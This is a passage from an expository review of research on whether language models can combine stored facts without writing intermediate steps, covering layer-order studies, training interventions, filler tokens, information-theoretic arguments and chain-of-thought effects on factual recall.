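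The clearest success came from joining a new fact to an old one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. Llama already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They made 17 such sets of about 20 facts, each linking invented people to real things, and asked 63 types of two-hop question. The results, averaged over the sets, were:

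- over 99% on the new facts alone
- about 65% on the old facts alone
- about 20% on the two-hop questions, without any written step.

If the model seldom gave the right answer without the old fact, it combined the two facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both. That is far from reliable, but no training document could have linked an invented person to Martin Odersky. Balesni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can't explain the result, which seems right for programming languages but a little less certain for some other sets. In one of their examples, Nadia was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

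The design comes from earlier work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who used only one kind of link, such as from a person to a city. The new version shows that the effect isn't limited to cities, though accuracy varied widely between kinds of fact.

Whether models seem able to derive facts silently depends on which facts are tested. The experiment with two invented facts, taken alone, could suggest that they never can, while tests on only famous songs and their performers could suggest that they do it all the time. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why including one fact the model already knew makes such a difference. The model did use the new fact about Nadia, which rules out the most natural explanation, that further training stores facts in an unusable form.

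### Lookups in the order of the layers

A forward pass has to identify the bridge entity before it reaches the layers that store the second fact, which is why it failed on the invented question about A's spouse.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this order in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They used Patchscopes, which takes a hidden state from the middle of one forward pass and inserts it into another. The second prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, ending in a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's hidden state with the one from the first pass. If the model then describes John Lennon, the inserted state must have contained information about him.

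When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine"). The answer became readable at layer 13.5, at the end of the question. This fits two lookups in sequence, with the result of the first moving to the end of the question in between. However, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, and in at most 75% for any of the models.

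When Llama 3 8B knew both facts but got the combined question wrong, the bridge entity appeared later than when it answered correctly, at layer 11.9 on average. Biran and colleagues take such delays as a sign that the first lookup finishes too late for the second. The averages only partly support this explanation. In wrong answers, the bridge entity appeared later in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two.

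Their intervention is better evidence. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and continued the forward pass, so that the state went through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one choice of the two layers produced the right answer.

A 32-layer model has 496 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and a case counted as a success if any one of them produced the correct answer. Like pass@k with a large $k$, this shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but not that anyone could identify it without already knowing it. Still, moving a state adds no information from outside the model, so in these cases the model already had the facts, and the order of computation was at least part of the problem.

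### Two routes to the same answer

Larger models may use a sequence of lookups alongside a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers traced which internal features influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and found both a two-hop route and a direct one. The later experiment that exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests this, because where such exchanges failed, the answer may not have depended on the bridge entity.

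Longer chains fit the simple picture of one lookup after another less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. In Llama's four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. If each lookup needed the result of the one before, the final answer could not appear before the first bridge entity. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity did appear before the answer, as expected.

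Liu and colleagues propose that early layers bring up many entities connected with the words of the question, including the answer, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early trace of the answer to an intuition, and found that it influenced the output more in the weaker model and on longer questions. This may be a shortcut, since a subject whose name already brings up the right answer four hops away has probably appeared near that answer in training. The inversion therefore gives more reason to doubt that correct answers to long questions always come from long derivations than to doubt that a derivation, when one takes place, follows the order of the layers.

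### The right order is not enough

Layer order can't explain the complete failure with Russ and Hay. If training put each fact in a random layer, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so the model should get about half the questions right. It might do better, since it could store some facts more than once.

Balesni and colleagues nevertheless tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained Llama 3 8B on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and then on two-hop questions, updating all layers. Accuracy without writing the intermediate step stayed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the couples in the training questions, but not for the others.

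They suspect that the bridge entity takes a different form as an output than as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from Hay as an input. To answer a two-hop question without writing the intermediate step, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, but nothing in the training on single facts makes the two forms match. Writing "Hay" solves this because the output becomes an ordinary input token.

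### What the second fact has to have been used for

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested an explanation of this kind in a small transformer with eight layers. They trained it from scratch on random facts about made-up symbols. Some of the facts also took part in two-hop training questions, while others appeared only on their own. The model learned all of them. Its success on new two-hop questions depended on which kind of fact came second:

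| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop questions | Used in two-hop questions | Perfect, after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop questions | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Used in two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | Close to chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Close to chance |

The first lookup worked in every case. By layer 5, the hidden state represented the bridge entity in much the same way whichever fact had led to it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by taking the bridge entity's state from one fact and inserting it into a question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly.

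The upper layers caused the difficulty with two-hop questions. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers look up the fact, and the answer is in the hidden state by layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert it into an output token, and a linear function can imitate that conversion almost perfectly. Training on a fact by itself therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look it up. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second.

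Two remedies support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues continued training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, feeding them hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. In the second, they sent the hidden states through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the lower layers' lookup. The model then succeeded on all four kinds of question.

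The table also suggests a possible explanation for the Llama 3 8B results. The model failed when the second fact was Hay's birthplace, which it had seen only in isolation. It succeeded with the creator of Scala, a fact it had learned from ordinary text, where people sometimes refer to a thing by description ("the language that Twitter's engineers moved to") and then say something about it. Such text could train the upper layers to do the lookup, and a new first fact about Nadia would then be enough. Nobody has checked whether the old facts that worked had appeared in text of this kind. Balesni and colleagues also tested only new first facts, so their experiment doesn't show how well a new fact would work as the second.

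### Training text that combines facts

If a model can use a fact as a second step only after seeing it combined with other facts, developers could add training texts that combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tried this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a birthday, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. The training text included an ordinary biography of everyone, but two-hop statements for only part of the population. The remaining people had friends and enemies only within their own group, so none of them ever served as a bridge in those statements.

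Without the extra statements, small models that answered 97% of single-fact questions got about 1% of two-hop questions right. Making the model six times larger, from 124 million to 774 million weights, didn't help.

The best of nine kinds of added text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the first group, and to 78% in a newer model design of similar size. These people's questions had not appeared in the final stage of training, when the models learned to answer questions. For people in the second group, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with every kind of text. Three-hop accuracy also stayed at 1–2%, even for the first group.

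Accuracy depended, surprisingly, on whether the added text named the bridge entity. Statements that left it out, of the form "the birthday of X's friend is …", raised accuracy to 54% in plain English and 71% in a compact database format. With statements that named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2%. Those statements helped only when combined with ones that left the name out. This is hard to reconcile with the partial success Balesni and colleagues had when a single document contained both facts and named the bridge. The models differ greatly, though, and Llama 3 8B had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

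Some of the 76% may be recall rather than derivation, because a text that gives the birthday of X's friend already states the combined fact. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations for particular people, not a general skill of combining facts. If so, deriving facts without writing the intermediate step would add very little to what the training text had already combined.

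Results from a model trained on ordinary text are slightly more encouraging. OLMo 7B is an open model whose developers published its training data in order, along with copies of the model from many points in training. Yang and colleagues tested 557 of these copies on 110 two-hop questions. The model learned both single facts behind each question, but the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of these, it learned to answer the single-fact questions before the combined one. So a model can learn a consequence that no training sequence stated, although this one did so for only about one question in eight.

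### The cost of each further hop

Yao and colleagues showed that small networks can derive answers over several hops without writing the intermediate steps, if training gives them enough practice. Their networks reached 100% accuracy even on four-hop questions. The test questions were new, but their combinations of facts came from the same population as those in training, so the networks had probably already used each fact in the position where the test required it.

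The amount of training data required grew quickly with the number of hops. In the larger dataset, each person had 20 relations and each question started from one of 100 people, so there were $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops. The third column of the table gives the smallest training set tested that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed after practice on shorter questions |
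|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | Not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each extra hop multiplied the requirement by ten, so Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. The factor of ten is rough because it is based on only three data points and they tested only a few sizes of training set. In their smaller dataset, with 10 relations per person, the factors were 5 and 4.

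The amount of training data needed seems to depend mostly on the number of combinations, and less on the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The share of possible questions that the networks needed also fell as the chains got longer, from half of the two-hop questions to an eighth of the four-hop ones.

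Models needed much less training data when training started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, as the last column shows. Mixing short and long questions from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages build the first lookups in the lower layers, and later stages add further lookups above them. Ordinary training text isn't ordered this way, and it contains few four-hop questions.

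The number of layers has to grow as well, in the worst case. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers, $H$ attention heads (components that each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way) and $p$ bits per number, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for some set of relations, provided there are at least $k+2$ entities and the attention pattern doesn't depend on which entity the question names. The proof treats the part of the question before the name as a message. By the time the network reads the name, everything it can use about the chain of relations has to fit into the outputs of its attention heads. If too few bits are available, two chains that lead to different answers will produce the same message.

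So the required number of layers grows linearly with the number of hops if everything else stays fixed, but the constant is tiny. The smallest GPT-2 design has $d = 768$ and $H = 12$, and with 32-bit numbers the denominator is about 2.4 million. For any chain shorter than that, the theorem requires at most one layer. The order in which the four-hop network used its bridge entities is still better evidence that real networks need more layers for more hops, but it comes from a single model.

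### Dots after the question

Newer and larger models can derive more facts without writing the intermediate step, and they do better still when meaningless filler text separates the question from the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which filler helped recent Gemini and Claude models answer multi-hop questions, although nobody had trained them to use it. With 300 tokens of counting as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. Even 18% is notable, since Yang and colleagues didn't try three-hop questions in 2024 because they expected hardly any successes. Greenblatt's questions differ from theirs, so comparing the results doesn't directly measure progress.

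Brauer and colleagues tested two very large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both are open, so researchers can examine what the models compute at the filler dots. In one task, for example, the model must give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so it has to find Chandigarh and then its last letter. The table gives accuracy without filler and with filler such as dots or counting.

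| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the question | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Gains were largest on the equations, which require no stored facts. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letters and not at all on the additions. Dots placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the dots' positions to process the text before them. Numbers in scrambled order helped less than numbers in order.

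The intermediate results were readable from the hidden states at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, so it had usually recalled the facts and failed to combine them.

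Brauer and colleagues checked whether the model used these states by copying them from one question into another that differed only in the recalled number. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases. Much more often, copying only made that answer more likely. So the model does part of the computation at the dots and still has other sources for the rest.

The effect is consistent with the theory that dots make a computation wider but not deeper. In the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. A model that can nearly do both lookups in one pass may benefit from doing parts of the work at 25 positions instead of one. More dots don't help the model use a fact that is available only in layers earlier than the one where the bridge entity appears.

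## Can text the model writes itself tell it anything new?

Unlike filler dots, a sentence such as "The spouse of A is B" has content that a later pass can read. But the model wrote that sentence using weights it already had, so it is hard to see how reading it back could give the model any new information.

### The data-processing argument

Information theory turns this doubt into a theorem. It measures uncertainty in bits, and someone who has to pick the right one of four equally likely cities is 2 bits short. The mutual information $I(W;T)$ between a fact about the world, $W$, and a text, $T$, is the average fall in an ideal reader's uncertainty about $W$ on seeing $T$. According to the data-processing inequality, processing a text can't increase this quantity. Let $\theta$ be the weights, which depend on the world through the training text, $X$ the prompt, and $C$ the chain of thought.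 If the model produces $C$ from $\theta$, $X$ and random numbers alone, then

$$I(W; C) \leq I(W; \theta, X) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(W; C \mid \theta, X) = 0.$$

The second statement means that a reader who had the model's weights and the prompt, and could work out everything they imply, would learn nothing about the world from the chain of thought.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this to school algebra, where two different misconceptions can lead a pupil to the same wrong answer. If a model sees only the problem and that answer, then however much it writes, its text adds no information about which misconception the pupil has. The pupil's working, or their answer to a second problem, could show which it is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling from the same inequality. If an answer is uncertain by 2 bits and the prompt supplies only 1,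 no model working from that prompt can supply more than half of the information. Leaving relevant context out of the prompt can only lower the ceiling.

The proof is sound, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false. One premise is that no outside information reaches the model while it writes. A search result or a correction from the user breaks this premise. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that models can't improve themselves indefinitely by training on their own output. But they point out that an agent working without human help could still bring in outside information by querying databases, reading instruments and running experiments. A person can also give feedback without writing anything. Picking the best of 200 drafts supplies up to 7.6 bits ($\log_2 200$).

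The argument also assumes, safely, that the random numbers have nothing to do with the question. A model may write "Porto" by luck, but nothing in the text distinguishes a lucky draw from an unlucky one.

The argument also implies that a calculator adds no information by Shannon's measure, even when it replaces "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" with "5", because its output follows from the numbers the model typed in. The measure assumes a reader who has already worked out everything that follows from what it has. Given weights that hold both facts about A's spouse, such a reader would be certain of Porto before the model wrote a word. A model that answers "Lisbon" has not worked this out, so the assumption does not hold for it.

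### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for readers with limited abilities. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to every possible answer. The reader's uncertainty about the answer $Y$ is the average surprisal of the best predictor in the set:

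$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is how far this uncertainty falls when the reader gets the input $X$ instead of no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$\mathcal{V}$ must let the reader ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information, and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller set, the inequality can fail. For example, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text by Shannon's measure, but Xu and colleagues point out that a reader who can only process ordinary language gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information for that reader.

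Suppose that questions like the one about A's spouse each have four equally likely cities as possible answers, and that the weights hold all the facts needed to answer them.

| Reader | Probability given to the right city | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader of the weights and the question | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| One forward pass, question only | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
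| One forward pass, question and written steps | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For a chain of thought, we want to know how much the steps add beyond the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure for such comparisons, and here it equals 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The ideal reader's row stays the same whether or not the model writes anything.

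These numbers depend heavily on $\mathcal{V}$. If the set contains every network of the model's size, whatever its weights, some network in it has memorised all the answers, and the question alone carries 2 usable bits. To describe a particular model, the set has to contain only that model's forward pass and some fixed guesses that ignore the input. Other sets can describe a design instead of a particular model. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit of limited depth and defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any such circuit can reach. A chain of thought that lifts a model above the ceiling can't come from a shallow computation, so its tokens must build on one another over many steps. Once the chain is complete, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it, because the model does so in one pass.

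Usable information also doesn't account for the computation used to write the text. In the table, the reader is a single pass, while the writer used many. If we count all those passes as one reader, the written steps add nothing, because this reader could have produced them from the question. So whether the text gives "the model" new information depends on whether "the model" means one pass or the whole process. Hongler and Emil faced the same ambiguity when they allowed an answer reached by chain-of-thought to count as either explicit or implicit knowledge. I think the single pass is the more useful reader to consider when explaining why the last pass gets the answer right.

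### Computation can also produce noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines what information computation can create for a reader with limited computing time. It starts with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules and its own games. By classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program determines the whole result.

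They look for the program that describes some data most briefly, among those that run within a time limit $T$. The description has two parts, the program itself and whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the program epiplexity, which measures the structure a reader can learn in the time available. The unpredictable remainder is the time-bounded entropy:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right],$$

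where $P^*$ is the program that makes the sum of the two smallest.

Both quantities can grow under a fixed, deterministic calculation. For example, a cryptographic random-number generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the seed's, but if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, a reader with limited time finds nearly every bit unpredictable. So a deterministic process can create information for such a reader, but in this case the new information is noise.

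Finzi and colleagues show the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, they kept improving with more training, because the rule produced patterns that were complicated but partly predictable. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

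This is good evidence that the data-processing inequality is the wrong guide for limited readers, but only indirect evidence about chain-of-thought, which Finzi and colleagues mention in passing. Their measures concern what a model can learn from a dataset, while a chain of thought has to make one particular answer easier to predict. Their results also imply that more computation doesn't by itself help a reader, so the steps have to be the right ones.

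### Facts learned apart

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation of which steps a model needs and why. Texts usually discuss a few closely related things. An article about France names its capital and an article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts describe the climate of "France's capital". A model trained on such texts learns each link well but has trouble combining them. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets the model use each link as it learned it.

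The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose geological surveys say which villages stand on chalk and whether their water is hard. Household guides say whether water is hard and whether kettles develop limescale. No text mentions both chalk and kettles. The invented figures are:

- 20% of villages stand on chalk.
- The water is hard in 90% of chalk villages and 20% of the others.
- Kettles develop limescale in 80% of villages with hard water and 10% of those with soft water.

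Across all villages, 34% have hard water, and limescale is a problem in about 34% too ($0.34 \times 0.8 + 0.66 \times 0.1$). If someone asks about a chalk village, a model that has never seen chalk and limescale together may fall back on this base rate and answer 34%. If it first writes down whether the water is hard, it can use both links:

$$P(\text{limescale} \mid \text{chalk}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

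For chalk villages, replacing 34% with 73% lowers the average surprisal from 1.30 bits to 0.84. The model reaches the correct 73% only as an average over many chains of thought. In nine chains out of ten, it writes that the water is hard and answers 80%, and in the tenth it writes that the water is soft and answers 10%. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten chains and found that error was high with fewer.

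Their explanation depends on three conditions. The training texts must cover overlapping neighbourhoods, so that a path of familiar links leads from the question to the answer. The links must be strong, because if they are weak, the base rate is already close to the truth. The intermediate item must carry all of the first item's influence on the last. If chalk affected kettles in some way other than through the water, the sum above would be wrong.

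Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables where the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. They assume a learner that fits its data but has a slight bias towards giving all values equal probability. For a pair that never occurs together, only the bias determines the direct estimate, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. Estimating through the intermediate variables gives a mixture of the true probability and 50%, which is closer to the truth unless the true probability is 50%. Trained transformers tend towards the base rate instead of 50%, and the theory doesn't explain why.

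They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training text listed the values of a few variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same text. They tested whether the transformers could estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

| What the training texts showed | Effect of writing intermediate variables first |
|---|---|
| Variables that directly influence each other | Much more accurate than answering at once |
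| Nearly all the variables every time | Little or no gain |
| Groups that did not match the real influences | No reliable gain, because the model had not learned the links |

With the first kind of training, the models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers chose them. Irrelevant variables didn't help. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the models were almost perfectly accurate without writing anything.

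Their figures fit the idea of a base-rate fallback less well than the summary suggests. Direct answers came close to the base rates mainly in models trained on the mismatched groups, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03. In models trained on the right neighbourhoods, the difference was about 0.115, compared with 0.134 when the researchers supplied the intermediate variables. So these models' direct answers were already far from the base rates, probably because they had partly combined the links without writing out the steps. Written steps still made the answers significantly more accurate.

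Locality explains why writing helps when a model has learned facts in separate places, as with Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace. It explains less about the five cups, where the prompt contains all the information and the difficulty is the number of swaps. In both cases, the information is available but the model can't use it in a single pass.

### How a valid deduction can be informative

Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. On a standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possible worlds it rules out. If a conclusion follows from premises, it is true in every world they leave open, so it rules out nothing further. By this definition, deduction never gives anyone new information, which is hard to believe of mathematics. In 1973 Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction".

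*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) reviews the main replies. Carl Hempel accepted the conclusion and held that a theorem can be new only psychologically, because we hadn't noticed that the axioms contained it. Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could simply see what follows from what. Truth tables are such a notation for propositional logic, because they list every combination of true and false.

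Hintikka distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information is the standard kind, and deduction never increases it. Surface information is what a person can actually calculate from the statements, and deductions increase it when they bring new individuals into the argument. He objected that it is strange to say people have depth information, because in logic with "all" and "some" no general method can determine how much of it a set of statements contains. But he regarded propositional logic as uninformative, because truth tables always give an answer.

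D'Agostino and Floridi extend his objection to propositional logic. A truth table for 100 simple statements has $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in every case. They argue that a person can't be said to have information that nobody could extract in practice. In their view, a deduction is informative when it requires temporary assumptions, and it is more informative the greater its depth, a notion D'Agostino later developed with Finger and Gabbay. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes deduction on this view as "informative, albeit non-empirical".

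That description fits chain-of-thought well. Written steps can give a model consequences of what it has stored, but not the result of an election held after its training ended. The logicians' measure of effort fits less well. Joining A's marriage to B's birthplace takes no temporary assumptions, so D'Agostino and Floridi would count it as uninformative, yet models often fail at this kind of step in a single pass. Whether a step is informative depends on how hard it is for the reader, and the steps that are hard for a transformer differ from those that are hard for a person with a truth table.

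### When a written step is false

A model's written steps can lead to a falsehood, unlike a valid deduction from true premises. The model may sample the wrong spouse, or it may have stored a false link. Suppose it has wrongly learned that only 10% of chalk villages have hard water. Working through the steps gives $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$, which is further from the true 73% than the base rate of 34% was. Averaging over more chains doesn't help, because they all rely on the same false link.

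Usable information can't be negative, but it is an average for the best permitted predictor. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which can be negative. It compares the probability that the right answer gets with the input and without it:

$$\log_2 f[x](y) - \log_2 f[\varnothing](y).$$

(Strictly, $f$ may be a different predictor in each term.) If a false step lowers the probability of "Porto" from 1/4 to 1/16, its value is −2 bits, and the model would have done better to ignore it. An ideal reader with the weights could check the step against everything else the weights imply, but the model may accept it in a single pass. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small Qwen model tended to follow a wrong answer that the experimenters had added at the end, even when the context included its own correct steps. Measuring how often false steps do harm in ordinary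 use requires experiments on recall.

### After the context is cleared

A written conclusion disappears with the context, as a pasted document does. In a new conversation, the model has to work out the birthplace of A's spouse again and may get a different result. Software can save the conclusion in a file, but the model can use it only when the software puts it into the prompt.

Developers have to train the model on the conclusion to make it available without the file. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied how training a model on its own outputs can help without outside information. They agree that a model can't create information it doesn't have. They argue that models often recognise a good answer more easily than they produce one, so training can teach a model to produce directly what it would otherwise find only through a search that takes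 a lot of compute. In one of their methods, the model generates many responses to each prompt, and a program keeps the one whose full text the model gives the highest probability. Training on these responses then changes the model's weights.

Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave better results than taking the most probable token at each step. When Huang and colleagues trained some of the models on the chosen responses, those models' performance also improved. The method works only if the original model already gives good responses a reasonable probability. Probable responses can also be false, so training on them can reinforce a false conclusion as easily as a correct one.

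Results from Prystawski and colleagues suggest that a model successfully trained on a text saying A's spouse was born in Porto could then give that birthplace without written steps. Their small transformers needed no such steps for pairs that had appeared together in training, and this text puts A and Porto together. Because of the reversal curse, though, the model might still be unable to say whose spouse was born in Porto.

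## Does chain-of-thought help a model recall facts that need no derivation?

Chain-of-thought often helps a model answer questions such as "Who wrote this book?", which have no bridge entity or other intermediate step to work out. Joining facts that the model learned separately therefore can't be the only way it helps. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not directly recall. That figure doesn't explain how the written text helps. The text may give the model more computation, put useful facts into the context, or just make the model's guesses more varied.

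### Two thousand questions, with thinking on and off

Gekhman and Herzig tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of short factual questions that are difficult for models. They used another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, covering the same four hard-to-guess relations as *Inside-Out*, such as spouses and record labels. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k.

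Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at high $k$ than for a single answer. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified.

A gap that persists at high $k$ is more interesting than a gap in single answers. If thinking only improves the odds of answers that the model already gives fairly often, the gap closes at high $k$, because with enough attempts the model will find those answers without thinking too. If thinking brings up answers that the model almost never gives otherwise, the gap stays open. The invented figures below show the difference for one question of each kind.

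| Effect of thinking | One answer, off | One answer, on | 100 answers, off | 100 answers, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better odds | 5% | 20% | 99% | 100% |
| New reach | 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 99% |

To summarise a whole curve in one number, Gekhman and Herzig took the relative gain at each $k$ and averaged the gains with weights proportional to $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left(\frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1\right).$$

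Here $A_k$ is pass@k with thinking on, $B_k$ is pass@k with thinking off, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights. About half of the weight goes to values of $k$ above 70, so $\Omega$ mostly measures reach. It was highest for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, and higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. However, $\Omega$ favours low starting points, because a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

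About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve a single fact, and the dataset labels the rest as needing several steps or some reasoning. If thinking helped mainly by breaking questions into parts, these complex questions should have gained more than the simple ones. Gekhman and Herzig found no sign of this, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they couldn't be sure that thinking helped on the complex questions at all. They conclude that the gains came from better recall in both groups. This makes sense for a dataset of obscure facts, where a model that splits a question correctly may still fail to recall one of the parts. Writing out the reasoning made an enormous difference in the two-hop tests by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, where the models already knew both facts.

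The comparison is weak evidence, though. There were few complex questions, so the confidence intervals are wide, and overlapping intervals don't show that two gains are equal. As Gekhman and Herzig point out, a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question.

Switching thinking off may also not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares six models and finds that the setting suppresses visible reasoning well on yes-or-no questions but less well on open-ended ones. Some models move their reasoning into the reply. If this happened in the recall tests, the models wrote some steps in both modes, and the measured gap understates the effect of writing out reasoning.

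### "Let me think." as filler

Thinking might help recall regardless of its content, because every extra token gives the model another forward pass before it has to answer. Gekhman and Herzig tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each thinking trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified, one answer | EntityQuestions, one answer |
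|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. With only one attempt per question, filler still seems to account for about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and Herzig stress that filler never matched real thinking, but they base this on the whole pass@k curve and on $\Omega$, so the content of the traces may matter most at high $k$.

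Part of the improvement could have come from the thinking mode itself, since the developers may have trained the model more heavily in that mode. To check this, Gekhman and Herzig tested a version with thinking on and a single "Let me think," which did consistently worse than the long version. Both versions use the same mode and neither contains information that helps answer the question, so the difference comes from length.

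On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, but results declined steadily at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. If only the extra passes mattered, longer filler should not have hurt results. The decline may be due to the very long runs of a repeated phrase, which are unlike the model's usual input.

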